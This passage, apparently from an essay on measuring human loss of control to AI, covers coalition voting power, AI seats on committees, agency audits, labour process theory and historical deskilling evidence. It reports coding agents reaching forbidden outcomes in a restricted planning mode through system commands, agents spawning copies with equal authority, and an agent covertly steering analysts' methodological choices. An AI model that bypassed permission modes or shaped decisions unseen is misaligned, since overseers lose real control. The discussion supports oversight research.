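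The formal condition is also a poor warning sign when nobody checks who is in the coalition. A board of five people that decides everything unanimously has only one minimal coalition, the whole board, yet it has lost no control to AI. A committee of five independent AI voters under majority rule has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the end state, even though it includes no people.

### Who counts as a voter

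All of these calculations need a list of players, which is easiest to make for bodies with written rules, such as boards, courts and regulators. Moon and Boudreaux consider their metrics applicable to a wide variety of decision-making processes. They may apply to the hospital, although an auditor would have to work out whether the person who writes the agent's instructions counts as a player. The players are much harder to identify when millions of buyers settle a price or a culture's views change.

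Official permissions are also an unreliable guide to who the players are. OpenCode has a planning mode that stops its main agent from editing files in the ordinary way. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could still run system commands in this mode, so it could reach the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode, each without a person's approval. An auditor who relied on the settings would have recorded a restriction that did not change which outcomes the agent could reach. It is better to start from an outcome, such as the hospital dropping a supplier, and trace every way it could come about.

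It can be unclear whose vote an AI seat represents. If the company that sells the system can update it to vote differently, the seat arguably belongs to the company's managers, and the hospital has lost control to other people. The "AI" label in the table would hide this, so an audit would have to record who can change each system's instructions.

AI systems may not be separate voters. If two AI seats on a five-seat committee run on the same model and always vote alike, they are in effect one voter with two votes. That voter needs only one of the three people to form a majority, but the people must all agree to win without it. It holds 50 percent of the Banzhaf voting power, compared with 40 percent for two independent AI voters. If three of the five seats are identical AI systems, they win every vote and hold 100 percent of the power. The committee has then reached the end state with two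 people still on it, although treating the seats as independent would put those people's share at 40 percent.

Finding out how alike the systems are takes more than checking which model each one runs on. Copies of the same model may disagree if they have different instructions, and models from different companies may have learned the same habits. High agreement doesn't prove dependence either, because two competent pharmacists also agree most of the time. The hospital could give each system the same past cases that had several reasonable answers, and see whether the systems still chose alike.

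The same problem exists between organisations. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, and may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. If a thousand hospitals each gave the same model one in five seats on a committee, every committee would report that AI held 20 percent of its seats, but none of their records would show that one model had a vote on all thousand committees.

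Copying can also distort the metrics in the other direction. In several of the settings that Chen and colleagues examined, an agent can start further agents with the same authority as its own. If an agent that can delete a file without approval starts nine copies, the number of one-member AI coalitions that can delete the file rises from one to ten, even though the ten agents together can do nothing that the original couldn't already do.

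### Whether people in a coalition use their judgement

Voting-power calculations describe what the rules allow. Coleman noted that they cannot by themselves predict behaviour, although they are a useful input to such predictions. The Banzhaf index measures what we called potential control for individuals and leaves out exercised control, so it gives a committee member who studies every supplier the same score as one who copies the agent's recommendation.

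An experiment with professional analysts suggests that the difference can be large. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that an agent may write the code and run the numbers but the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether an organisation should extend or end a programme. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its side, and the analysts did not know that it had an assigned preference.

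The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61 percent. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

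The agent also favoured a final recommendation, again chosen by coin flip. This had a much smaller effect, moving the analysts' recommendations by about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the agent's influence seems to have come earlier, through choices about method that shaped what the analysts later saw as the evidence. This is close to agenda control, and a record of who made the final recommendation would not have shown it.

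The analysts may have had good reason to go along with the AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The analysts with AI also finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. A hospital could reasonably accept the AI's influence on a single analysis in return for these gains. According to the article, the researchers worry more that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

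Suppose the drug committee's five human members each consult the same model about a close decision, and each independently follows its preference 86 percent of the time. A majority would then side with the model about 98 percent of the time, even though the AI has no seat or veto and therefore no Banzhaf power. The trial did not test committees, and real members would talk to one another, which might expose a weak argument or spread it. Still, the calculation shows that an AI with no formal power could largely determine a committee's close decisions.

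### Agency audits and minimum human participation

Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but they have no comparable test for this effect. Boudreaux would look at trends, including how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many.

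These audits would have to examine both the model and particular uses of it. Chen and colleagues found that the Codex assistant could produce 53 percent of the outcomes on their list on its own in the modes with a reviewer, and all of them in Full Access mode. For each kind of decision, an audit of the drug committee would need a record of who can propose, remove, approve, block and later undo an option. It would also need to establish which model each AI system uses, who can change the system's instructions, and which options the system excluded. Hospitals probably have the approvals on file already, but excluded options are harder to audit because a system may not record them.

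Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Each area's minimum would depend on what it needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They propose that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

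One possible minimum is that every decisive coalition must include at least one person, which would prevent AI systems from deciding alone. The drug committee would satisfy this rule with two AI seats and break it with three. The committee with the AI shortlist would also satisfy it, because each of its decisive coalitions contains three people and one agent, but those people can't choose a supplier that the agent leaves out. That committee would fail a rule that at least one decisive coalition must consist entirely of people.

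Applying the stricter rule to every decision would be excessive. A hospital may want a system that can stop a dangerous order without anyone's permission, and it loses little control if people can remove the system on their own authority. The rule makes most sense for decisions about the delegation itself, such as who draws up the shortlist, what the agent may do and when to switch it off. If those decisions require the agent's cooperation, the hospital no longer has the authority to take the task back.

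Any minimum would also give organisations a reason to appoint people who approve whatever reaches them. A rule that puts a person in every coalition can't ensure that the person reads the file. Herdagdelen and colleagues' method offers a partial check. An organisation could randomise which of two options its agent favours and measure how often the decision follows. Nobody would have to receive bad advice, provided both options were defensible. An influence as strong as the one on the analysts' methods would be detectable within a few dozen decisions, but an auditor would need roughly 270 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 17 percentage points. A committee that decided one matter a month would take more than twenty years to make that many decisions.

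## Labour process theory and the control of work

Voting-power calculations suit committees, but people also delegate much work to AI agents in jobs where nobody votes. Labour process theory is a tradition in sociology that studies who controls the labour process, which is the way people plan, divide, carry out and supervise work. Its researchers have argued for half a century about how workers lose control of their jobs and how to recognise the loss. In most of their cases, managers gained the control that workers lost, so the theory needs some adjustment before it fits AI agents.

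### What an employer buys

Karl Marx distinguished labour power, a person's capacity to work, from labour, the work the person actually does. An employer pays for the capacity. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) contrasts this with buying materials. A factory owner who buys a ton of iron knows what will go into the product, but when the owner hires a machinist for a day, nobody knows in advance how much the machinist will do or how well, because that depends on the machinist's experience and mood, the tools and the supervision. In Marx's theory, profit comes from the work people do beyond what covers their wages, so the owner wants as much work as possible out of each day, while the workers have little reason to want the same.

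Early employers tried to avoid the problem by buying finished work. Merchants handed out materials, families spun or wove at home, and the merchants paid by the piece. According to *The rediscovery of the labour process*, this system gave the producers direct control of the labour process. Merchants knew what each piece would cost, but materials went missing, quality varied and production was slow. They also could not change how the families worked. To do that, employers had to bring workers under one roof and manage them.

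The Brighton Labour Process Group argued in *The Capitalist Labour Process* (1977) that employers have to keep re-establishing their control over work because markets, products and methods keep changing. If so, any audit of who controls a job will go out of date.

### Braverman's argument

Braverman spent fourteen years in the metal trades, starting as a coppersmith. His argument begins with the fact that a person can plan a product and have someone else make it, which a spider can't do with its web. A craft worker both plans and carries out the work. Braverman argued that employers separated planning from execution, and he found the clearest account of how they did it in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management".

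Managers begin by gathering the workers' knowledge. A machinist at a lathe had to choose the speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and much else. Taylor counted twelve such variables and spent 26 years experimenting with them, running at least 30,000 tests and cutting up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He put the results into slide rules that gave the best combination for each job, and machinists had to follow instructions based on the slide rules instead of using their own judgement.

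Next, managers move the planning out of the workshop. Taylor wanted all possible "brain work" to go to a planning department. He told a committee of the US Congress that many workers were intelligent enough to study their own work scientifically, but that they had neither the time nor the money. Dividing a job also saves wages, as Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832. If one person does the whole job, the employer must pay that person for the skill its hardest part requires, but if the job is divided, only the person who does the hardest part needs that skill.

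Finally, managers use their monopoly of knowledge to direct each step. Taylor's planners set out every worker's task, method and time allowed at least a day ahead. By Taylor's account, a labourer he called Schmidt loaded pig iron at Bethlehem Steel for a whole day, lifting and resting only when a man with a watch told him to. Schmidt moved 47.5 tons a day instead of 12.5, for about 60 percent more pay. Only about one man in eight on the gang was physically able to keep up.

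Braverman thought that employers used machines for the same purpose, although the machines did not require it. His main example is numerical control, in which a coded tape guides a machine tool. Machinists already knew enough about cutting metal to write the programs themselves, but companies divided the work among a programmer, a typist who punched the tape and an operator who tended the machine. One respondent to a University of Michigan survey said that training a conventional operator cost about twelve times as much as training an operator for the new machines. Braverman took this to mean that training would last four months instead of four years.

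He attributed this to competition rather than malice. After Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line, none of Ford's hundreds of competitors could last long without one. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about firms that keep people in charge while their rivals let AI decide.

Braverman also offered an explanation for why so few people noticed. Many of the new factory workers came from farms, had never practised the craft and took the divided work as normal. Some of the experienced workers won promotion to the planning office. Over several generations, the standard for skilled work also fell. Craft apprenticeships had rarely lasted less than four years, but by the 1970s people called a job skilled if it took a few weeks to learn. The same could happen much faster with AI agents. A buyer who joins the hospital in year three has never chosen a supplier and won't report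 having lost the choice. Surveys of whether people have enough control could miss this kind of loss unless researchers also ask which decisions people make and compare the answers with an earlier record.

### Control through autonomy and consent

Later theorists thought Braverman had described only one way of controlling workers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews these theories for researchers who design workplace technology. Andrew Friedman called Taylor's approach direct control and contrasted it with responsible autonomy, in which managers give workers some leeway and count on them to use it in the firm's interest. Managers turn to responsible autonomy when workers resist or when the work is too complicated to prescribe.

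Richard Edwards divided control into directing work, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. Under what he called simple control, the boss of a small firm does all three in person, often through bullying and favouritism. Under technical control, managers build the direction into the machinery, as with an assembly line that sets the pace. Under bureaucratic control, they rely on written rules, job grades and the promise of a career. An AI agent could be part of any of these. An agent that hands out tasks provides technical control, while one that scores employees against company policy is closer to bureaucratic control.

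Michael Burawoy asked why workers cooperate as much as they do. In the machine shop he studied, workers treated their production quotas as a game they called "making out". They enjoyed beating the quota and outdoing each other, so they worked hard for the company without being forced to. Their choices were real but did not affect who set the quotas or who kept the profit. Braverman had been harsher about worker participation schemes, in which managers let people choose among a few fixed options on unimportant matters. The drug committee that votes on an agent's shortlist may be in a similar position, except that its decisions matter.

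In the 1990s, Paul Thompson and other theorists reduced what they agreed on to a "core theory" of four claims:

- The labour process deserves special attention because it is where workers produce the surplus that employers keep.
- Competition forces employers to keep changing how people work.
- Employers need some system of control, because hiring people doesn't guarantee that they will do the work.
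- Workers and employers have conflicting interests, but employers also need workers' initiative, so workers' responses range from resistance to consent.

Deskilling, a fall in the skill a job requires or a worker has, is not one of the core theory's claims. If history shows that machines often raised skill, that is evidence against Braverman's thesis but not against the core theory.

### Objections to Braverman

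Critics have accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered them in his introduction, where he called himself a modernizer and said that any nostalgia he felt was for an age yet to come, in which workers would understand and run advanced technology themselves.

This answers the charge about Braverman's motives, but his baseline is still a problem. The sociologist Michel Crozier argued that many of the French women in dull office jobs would have been labourers, seamstresses or maids thirty years earlier, so the office work might be a promotion for them. Braverman dismissed this as an old excuse of Taylor's. Crozier still seems right that a job can get worse while the people who do it become better off. Anyone measuring a loss of control therefore has to decide whether to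 track the job or the people.

Another common objection is that Braverman's workers are passive. He replied that he had deliberately left workers' consciousness and political struggle out of the book, because nobody yet understood the working class well enough to say anything useful about them. This is a fair defence of the book, but a measurement that leaves out resistance will overstate managers' control. Qin and Cheon describe London bus drivers who chose not to activate the performance monitors on their buses, or who drove just well enough to keep expectations low, although the company's records would presumably have shown a monitoring system on every bus.

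The most serious objection is that Braverman treated deskilling as a law. New technology also creates demand for new skills, and its effects vary between occupations and between ways of using the same tool. John Bellamy Foster, who introduced the 1998 edition, replied that Braverman claimed knowledge would become concentrated among a few engineers and managers while most workers lost it, not that average skill would fall. Foster called this a general tendency that other forces can modify.

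The reply is faithful to the book, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If skilled jobs multiply, a defender can count them as the upper pole or attribute them to some other force. The thesis can be tested only for a particular occupation and period, which is how historians and economists have studied it. Vidal makes a different criticism of labour process theory in *The forces of production, lean production and management*, drawing on a study of 31 American manufacturing firms. He argues that the forces of production, which include technology, develop partly independently of the relations between owners and workers. If so, a new machine may take over a worker's decisions without having been introduced for that purpose. *Defending Marx and Braverman* rejects the idea that Braverman's insights are out of date, and attributes his declining influence to a wider retreat from class analysis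 after events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

### What the theory suggests measuring

An auditor can use the theory without accepting Marx's account of profit. Braverman's cases suggest five questions to ask about any job, and the answers for a machine shop and for the hospital's purchasing department look quite different.

| Question | Skilled machinist | Numerical control | Hospital agent in year three |
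|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task in detail? | The machinist, from a drawing | A programmer in the office | The agent, within limits set by the director |
| Who knows how to do the work? | The machinist | Programmers and engineers | Partly the agent, partly buyers who still remember |
| How long does training take? | About four years | About four months for an operator | Unclear, because the hospital may no longer train buyers |
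| Who sets the pace? | Mostly the machinist | The programmer, through the tape | The agent |
| Who can refuse? | The machinist, who is hard to replace | The operator, at greater risk of dismissal | The buyer, but only if she reads the order |

Asking who sets the task is a good way to track control rather than use. Two workers could use AI for the same number of hours, with one giving it instructions and the other receiving them. According to Qin and Cheon, Holm and Lorenz found that AI reduces workers' autonomy at every skill level when it gives the orders. The answer can also change well before anyone's skill fades. The weakness of this measure is that an organisation can name a person as the owner of a task that person takes no part in.

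Knowledge is harder to fake. An auditor could pick last Tuesday's insulin order and ask the buyer and the director, separately, why it went to that supplier and what would have changed the choice. If neither can answer without asking the agent, the hospital has lost knowledge, and its organisation chart doesn't show the loss. The auditor has to ask without warning, or people will look up the answers.

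Training time is easy to compare across decades, but it is a late indicator because employers usually shorten training only after changing the job. It can also fall for good reasons, such as better teaching. Formal qualifications are a poor substitute. Braverman quotes a personnel director at the chemical company Monsanto who said that most factory jobs needed only sixth-grade reading and arithmetic, while employers used high school diplomas to screen applicants. It is better to measure how long a new employee takes to learn to do the job unaided.

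The pace of approvals is probably the earliest sign of lost control. If the agent produces 300 orders a day and one buyer has to approve them in a seven-hour shift, she has 84 seconds for each. Although she still formally decides every order, she no longer controls how carefully she examines it. Most purchasing software could supply these figures, though a buyer can inflate her recorded reading time by leaving an order open on the screen.

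How buyers were treated after rejecting an order is more informative than how often they rejected one. If they had to justify each refusal in writing, while colleagues who approved everything did not have to justify their approvals, the hospital is discouraging refusal regardless of its policy.

The machinist and the buyer both lose control, so the record must also show who or what gained it.

### Freelancers who check the work of AI

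Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, applies the idea of deskilling to freelancers. Clients increasingly have AI produce a first draft and then hire someone to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers have no employer to train them and learn mostly through paid jobs, so a writer who spends the day correcting machine drafts gets less practice at writing. Clients also tend to think anyone can make corrections, which pushes pay down further. Rajpal expects AI to take over the checking as well, leaving these freelancers without their old skills or new ones to replace them.

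Translators went through this earlier, when machine translation improved and much of their work changed from writing translations to repairing them at lower rates. Repairing a translation can be harder than starting from scratch, because a fluent sentence may hide a mistake. Unlike most online freelancers, translators had professional associations that published guidance on rates. Rajpal sees the same change in software, where coding agents write more of the code and people increasingly review it.

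The evidence for the full argument is still thin. Rajpal's account of what clients now ask for comes from an unfinished interview study, and Rajpal predicts the loss of skill but did not measure it. Research that Rajpal cites does show that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings, and that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest. But freelancers can lose income without losing skill, so these findings do not confirm the prediction.

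It is also unclear how the argument fits Braverman's, because inspection belonged to management in Taylor's system, so a move from producing to checking should be a promotion. Sometimes it is. A senior engineer who reviews an agent's code, rejects the design and tells it to start again has more control over the product than before. But Rajpal's freelancers check the work without getting a manager's authority. The client chose the task and the tool, and decides whether to accept the result. The AI made most of the small choices about wording or structure, and the freelancer is paid to fix only the ones that are clearly wrong.

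So the control the freelancer loses goes partly to the client, who gains bargaining power, and partly to the AI. A platform could measure how much control reviewers have kept by recording whether they may discard a draft and start again at the same hourly rate. Falling pay would be a weaker indicator, since it could mean that more people are competing for the work.

### When managers delegate the planning

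Braverman expected some managers to lose control too. As companies grew, the old factory owner's tasks became departments with their own clerks and supervisors, and office managers timed the clerks much as Taylor had timed machinists. Fewer and fewer people did the planning. Braverman's theory can therefore explain a hospital's purchasing manager losing her decisions to the director. It is less clear whether the theory still applies when the director also leaves the planning to the agent.

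Machine learning resembles Taylor's first step. Qin and Cheon describe it as a way of absorbing skills from data, much as earlier machines took over the knowledge of craft workers. But Taylor's managers could read the slide rule and change the instructions machinists got from it. The hospital's director can't read an AI model in this way, and the company that trained it may not fully understand its choices either. It therefore isn't clear that anyone now has the knowledge the workers have lost.

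Workers can also lose skill without a manager who wants them to. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) links deskilling to a wider loss of human autonomy and cites a survey by Microsoft researchers in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show whether either caused the other, and people may trust AI more on easy tasks. But if reliance does weaken skill, self-employed people could lose theirs just as Taylor's machinists did.

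Braverman would probably have doubted that control can pass to a machine. He found it ironic that people saw machinery as an alien force that subjugates humanity, when it was the instrument of whoever owned it. His view is a good starting point. Qin and Cheon report, for example, that search engine specialists have to answer for performance figures that depend on an algorithm they don't control. Their managers don't control it either, but the search company can change it, so the control that seems to come from the algorithm comes at least partly from another firm.

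The rule assumes that owners can direct what they own. They could direct numerically controlled machines, because a person wrote each program and could rewrite it. They may not be able to direct an agent that makes its own plans, even if they can always switch it off. The theory does allow for forces that no person controls, since competition compels owners too. But competition only limited what Ford's rivals could choose, and somebody in each factory still set the speed of the line. Braverman and his successors had no reason to describe a workplace in which nobody sets the pace of work.

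The theory's explanation of conflict also doesn't apply well to AI agents. Workers hold back effort because they and their employer want different things from the working day, but an AI agent earns no wage and doesn't get tired. It may still fail to do what the hospital wants, so the director again has a capacity that might not produce the right work. In one respect, the director is like the merchant who bought cloth by the piece and had little say in how the families made it.

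A hospital that orders supplies through an AI agent could find out who controls the ordering by trying to change it. Suppose the hospital decides that a fifth of its orders should go to local suppliers. An auditor asks the buyer to make the change, then the director, then the agent's vendor, and checks the orders a month after each attempt. If the director succeeds where the buyer fails, control has moved between people inside the hospital. If only the vendor succeeds, control has moved to people outside it. If the agent keeps returning to its old suppliers no matter who gives the instruction, people have lost that decision to the AI, at least until they replace the agent.

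This test does well on most of the four criteria. It measures control directly, shows who gained it, and is hard to game if an outsider picks the change. It gives an early warning only if the hospital repeats it, and each round takes months.

The result also affects what people can do about the loss. Workers who lose control to a manager can bargain or strike. Braverman's remedy was for workers to learn the engineering that managers had monopolised and run production themselves. Taylor's machinists could in principle have done this, because the planning office had the results of his experiments in writing. The hospital's buyers could do the same only if someone had kept a record from which a person could learn how to choose a supplier.

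## What past mechanisation did to skill and autonomy

In 1894 the US Congress ordered a record of how people had made things by hand before factories took over. The men who knew both the old and new methods were "fast passing away", and the information was becoming harder to collect each year. This record and two later cases are the best-known evidence of how machines affected workers' skill and control. Since we know the outcomes, we can ask which statistics would have shown the change at the time.

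### From hand shops to factories

Agents of the US Department of Labor spent five years on the Hand and Machine Labor study of 1899. For each of 672 products, they compared a producer using hand methods with one using machine methods, and matched the operations step by step. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, give the example of men's laced shoes. A shoemaker working by hand did 72 tasks, while the factory divided the work into 173, of which 80 used steam power. The tables were so detailed that Carroll Wright, the commissioner in charge, said in 1900 that nobody could add them up.

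Economists did so more than a century later. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) used job titles to classify workers as skilled or less skilled in 4,398 matched operations from 550 products. On average, skilled workers did 44 percent of the work on an operation in the hand shops and 13 percent in the factories. If longer operations count for more, the fall is smaller, from 37 to 16 percent. In 30 percent of the operations, less skilled workers had completely replaced skilled ones.

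Craft workers' share also fell in factory operations that used no powered machinery, from 42 to 18 percent, so machines alone do not explain the decline. These operations made up 45 percent of the factory operations in the comparison.

Measuring the effect of the machines alone is difficult because factory owners chose where to install them. To address this, a member of Atack and colleagues' team who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs describing each task by whether a machine could have done such work by 1900, without looking at the study's results. "Cutting" and "sewing" were classed as work a machine could have done, unlike "overseeing" and "marking". Using these groups to separate the effect of powered machinery from the owners' reasons for choosing it, the researchers estimated that it raised the chance that an operation lost skill by about 10 percentage points. Since 55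 percent of factory operations used power, this accounts for 5.6 points, or 16 percent, of the 35.7 points to be explained.

The division of labour seems to have mattered more. The average worker did 49 percent of a product's operations in the hand shops and 9 percent in the factories. This difference accounts for about 45 percent of the deskilling, although Atack and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it was the cause.

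The study probably overstates how far manufacturing as a whole had changed, because its agents looked for the most advanced factories. Job titles are also a rough measure of skill. The most common title was "machine hand", which the researchers counted as semi-skilled. Yet a writer in 1912 thought that running a shoe-trimming machine took skill and close attention. The man at the machine held each shoe against a fast revolving blade, and a small slip would ruin it.

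Control is even harder to infer from job titles, but the tasks provide some evidence. A third of the factory tasks had no counterpart in the hand shops, and about a fifth of these new tasks involved supervising workers, or inspecting and finishing the product. In the hand shops, the shoemaker had inspected his own work. According to Atack and colleagues, factories needed this supervision, inspection and finishing because no single worker was responsible any longer for how the product turned out.

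Statistics of the time would mostly not have shown this. In 1897 the Department of Labor put skilled workers and machine operatives in the same occupational group, so a craftsman could become a machine hand without changing the totals. Alba Edwards of the Census Bureau separated the two in a 1917 article, when factories had already been replacing hand shops for decades. Wages would have been hard to interpret, because factories needed only about a seventh of the labour time to make the same product, so an owner could pay well for work that required little skill. The most informative figure, the share of operations each worker performed, could have been calculated for a single product in 1899, but not for all the products together until computers could process the tables.

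### Who may program the machine

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools, describes two ways engineers could automate a lathe or a milling machine after the Second World War. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. In numerical control, Braverman's main example, a programmer used a drawing to code the movements on tape. Only record-playback depended on the machinist's skill for every new program.

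Numerical control won, with heavy backing from the US Air Force. Noble argued that this was partly because managers wanted to take control of production away from the shop floor. There was also a technical reason. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with shapes so complicated that a machinist could hardly have cut the first one for a machine to record. This explains the outcome well in aircraft factories, but less well in ordinary machine shops, which made simpler parts.

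Managers who bought numerically controlled machines could still decide who wrote the programs. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* quotes Harley Shaiken, an analyst at MIT, as saying that the technology made the total elimination of skill possible but not inevitable. In his view, managers objected to skill only as "a roadblock to managerial control over production". Later machines had built-in computers, so an operator could write or correct a program on the spot if the company allowed it.

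Suppose two shops buy the same numerically controlled machine at the same time. One lets its machinists edit the programs, and the other locks the editing functions and gives the key to an office. A count of such machines would show no difference between the shops. Job titles would show none either if both shops kept calling their operators machinists, and a union contract might keep wages the same for years. Training time would eventually differ, but only after the second shop began hiring people who never learned to program.

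The rule about who may edit a program would show the difference on the day of installation. It concerns control rather than use, and shows who gained the control the machinist lost. But a company can grant the right to edit but allow no time for it, so an auditor should also count how many of last month's program changes came from the shop floor. Official statistics recorded neither the rule nor the number of these changes.

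### One bank, two departments

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) studies a large American bank, called Cabot Bank in the paper, after it began to process digital images of checks. Two departments in the same building used the technology, and their jobs changed in opposite ways.

The downstairs department handled 2.8 million checks a day. Until the mid-1990s, proof machine operators did most of the work. An operator received a bundle of several hundred checks from a shop, took out the staples, typed in each amount, compared the total with the deposit slip and tracked down any error. After computers took over part of this work, managers split the remaining tasks into narrow jobs.

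About 3 percent of the checks went upstairs because of a problem such as an overdraft or a request to stop payment. Jobs there had been narrow. One employee, for example, might only verify signatures on checks for more than $2,000. When the images arrived, managers combined several linked tasks into more complex jobs.

The tasks themselves may be part of the explanation. Autor and colleagues cite a theory that managers create single-task jobs when tasks are largely unrelated, and broader jobs when doing one task helps with the next. Removing staples doesn't help anyone type numbers, but someone who knows that a customer has stopped a payment is probably better placed to deal with an overdraft on the same account.

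The case is also relevant to the argument that competition forces firms to give up human control. According to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account of the same research, Cabot was under increasing pressure to process checks more efficiently. The same pressure and technology still produced two kinds of job, so managers had some choice, though they may eventually lose it. Autor and colleagues point out that many economists expect competition to select the most efficient arrangement in the long run, if there is one.

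The evidence comes from a single bank. The researchers held 25 interviews over 15 months and watched each department at work for about ten hours, but they arrived in 1998 and had to reconstruct the earlier jobs from long-serving employees' memories and trade journals. They also studied how broad and complex the jobs were, which does not show how much the clerks could decide, because a clerk who deals with overdrafts, signatures and stopped payments may still have to follow a fixed rule for each.

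Spending on computers would not have revealed the difference between the two floors. The bank had wage records for both departments, but pay reflects many things besides control. Comparing lists of who performed each task before the change and a month after it would have shown the split. If the lists had also recorded who could decide to pay an overdraft, they would have shown whether the broader jobs carried more authority.

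### Complexity and autonomy

Researchers argued about deskilling from the mid-1970s until about 1990 without settling it. Fraser, in *Deskilling*, thinks this was mainly because the two sides meant different things by skill. Those who saw deskilling were mostly talking about workers' loss of control over their work, while those who saw rising skill were talking about how much workers had to know.

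In *Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983), the sociologist Kenneth Spenner distinguished two dimensions of skill and proposed measuring both. Substantive complexity is the level, scope and integration of the mental, interpersonal and manual tasks in a job. Autonomy-control is the leeway a worker has over what to do, how to do it and how fast. An accountant who must apply intricate tax rules exactly as written has a complex job with little autonomy, while someone who runs a market stall may have a simpler job with far more.

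More complex jobs usually give workers more control, because a supervisor can't easily write instructions for a job full of unexpected choices. Fraser reports that earlier studies found correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between complexity and control. Squaring these correlations shows that the two share between a quarter and a half of their variation. The rest is independent, so a measure of complexity is a poor substitute for a measure of control.

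The complexity of work and the autonomy of workers can also follow different trends. *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004), relying on a review by Spenner, reports that most studies of the whole US economy found a modest rise in complexity. Long records of autonomy are much scarcer. In Britain during the 1990s, jobs made increasing use of people's skills while workers' autonomy fell, so a measure that tracked only qualifications or the difficulty of the work would have shown an improvement.

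Adler considers autonomy the wrong measure. He thinks the focus on it reflects nostalgia for the independent craftsman, and points out that people who lose autonomy become more dependent on one another, which can mean collaboration as well as coercion. He has a point if control means reliably achieving one's goals. A surgeon in a hospital team has less freedom than one who operates alone, and probably gets better results. But whether the surgeon has gained or lost control depends on how much say they have in what the team does. A useful survey would therefore ask about influence over shared decisions as well as freedom from instructions.

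### Attewell's critique and the composition problem

The sociologist Paul Attewell attacked Braverman's thesis in *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987), using the computerisation of clerical work as his main test. One of his objections, which Spenner shared, was that case studies cannot show a general trend. A researcher who looks for workplaces that have lost skill will find some, but even ten good studies of them would not show how common they are.

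An earlier paper, *Computing and Organizations* (Attewell and Rule, 1984), distinguished two kinds of deskilling that participants in the debate often confused. A job can come to require less skill, or employment can shift towards jobs that always required less. Attewell's own research on insurance companies found both upgrading and deskilling within occupations, with upgrading more common. Several studies of the whole economy had found little deskilling within occupations since 1949. Attewell and Rule did not think these studies disproved such deskilling, because the studies relied on government job ratings of disputed quality. They called for surveys of representative samples.

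The jobs counted within an occupation can also change. *The upgrading and downgrading of occupations* argues that this explains much of the apparent decline of clerical work. If a company gives its most experienced clerks the title of administrator, the average skill of the remaining clerks falls, even though everyone does the same work as before.

Shifts in employment can just as easily hide a real loss of control. Suppose a company measures the discretion of its 100 employees on a scale from 0 to 10.

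| Job | Workers at the start | Discretion at the start | Workers ten years later | Discretion ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 80 | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Analyst | 20 | 8 | 60 | 7 |
| Average | | 4.8 | | 5.4 |

The average has risen by 0.6 even though each job has lost one point, because 40 positions have moved to the job with more discretion. To separate the two effects, the company can calculate what the average would be now with the original mix of jobs. That gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8, a fall of one point. The change in the mix then added 1.6.

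The rise of 0.6 is partly real. A clerk who became an analyst went from 4 to 7 and has more say than before, while an analyst who stayed in the same job has less. To measure both changes, the company would have to follow individual people as well as jobs.

Dismissals can produce the same effect without anyone gaining. If the company had dismissed 70 clerks and kept everyone else, the remaining 10 clerks and 20 analysts would average 5.7. The survey would no longer include the dismissed clerks, who lost the most control.

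Adler's figures show professional and technical workers growing from 4 to 16 percent of the American workforce between 1900 and 2000, while factory operatives and labourers fell from 26 to 12 percent. He reasonably sees this as an upgrading of skill. But farmers also fell from 20 percent of the workforce in 1900 to 2 percent by 1970. A farmer's daughter who took an office job may have counted as a step up in skill while having less control over her working day than her father had.

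*Placing job characteristics in context*, an analysis that pooled surveys since 1975, found that workers on average reported more autonomy over time. Jobs may have gained autonomy, or employment may have moved towards jobs that already had it. Fraser tried to separate these possibilities in Australian data from 2001 to 2008, using a measure of how far jobs used and developed people's skills. The highest-scoring occupations grew from 34.8 to 37.4 percent of the sample and the lowest-scoring ones shrank, which should have raised the average score slightly, but it ended where it began. This would fit a small decline in scores within jobs, although eight years of survey answers are limited evidence.

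Counting job titles would miss a decline in skill within an occupation. *Estimating the Nature of Technological Change* (2022) finds from US data that changes in the skills people use within an occupation can be much larger than those caused by movement between occupations.

### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

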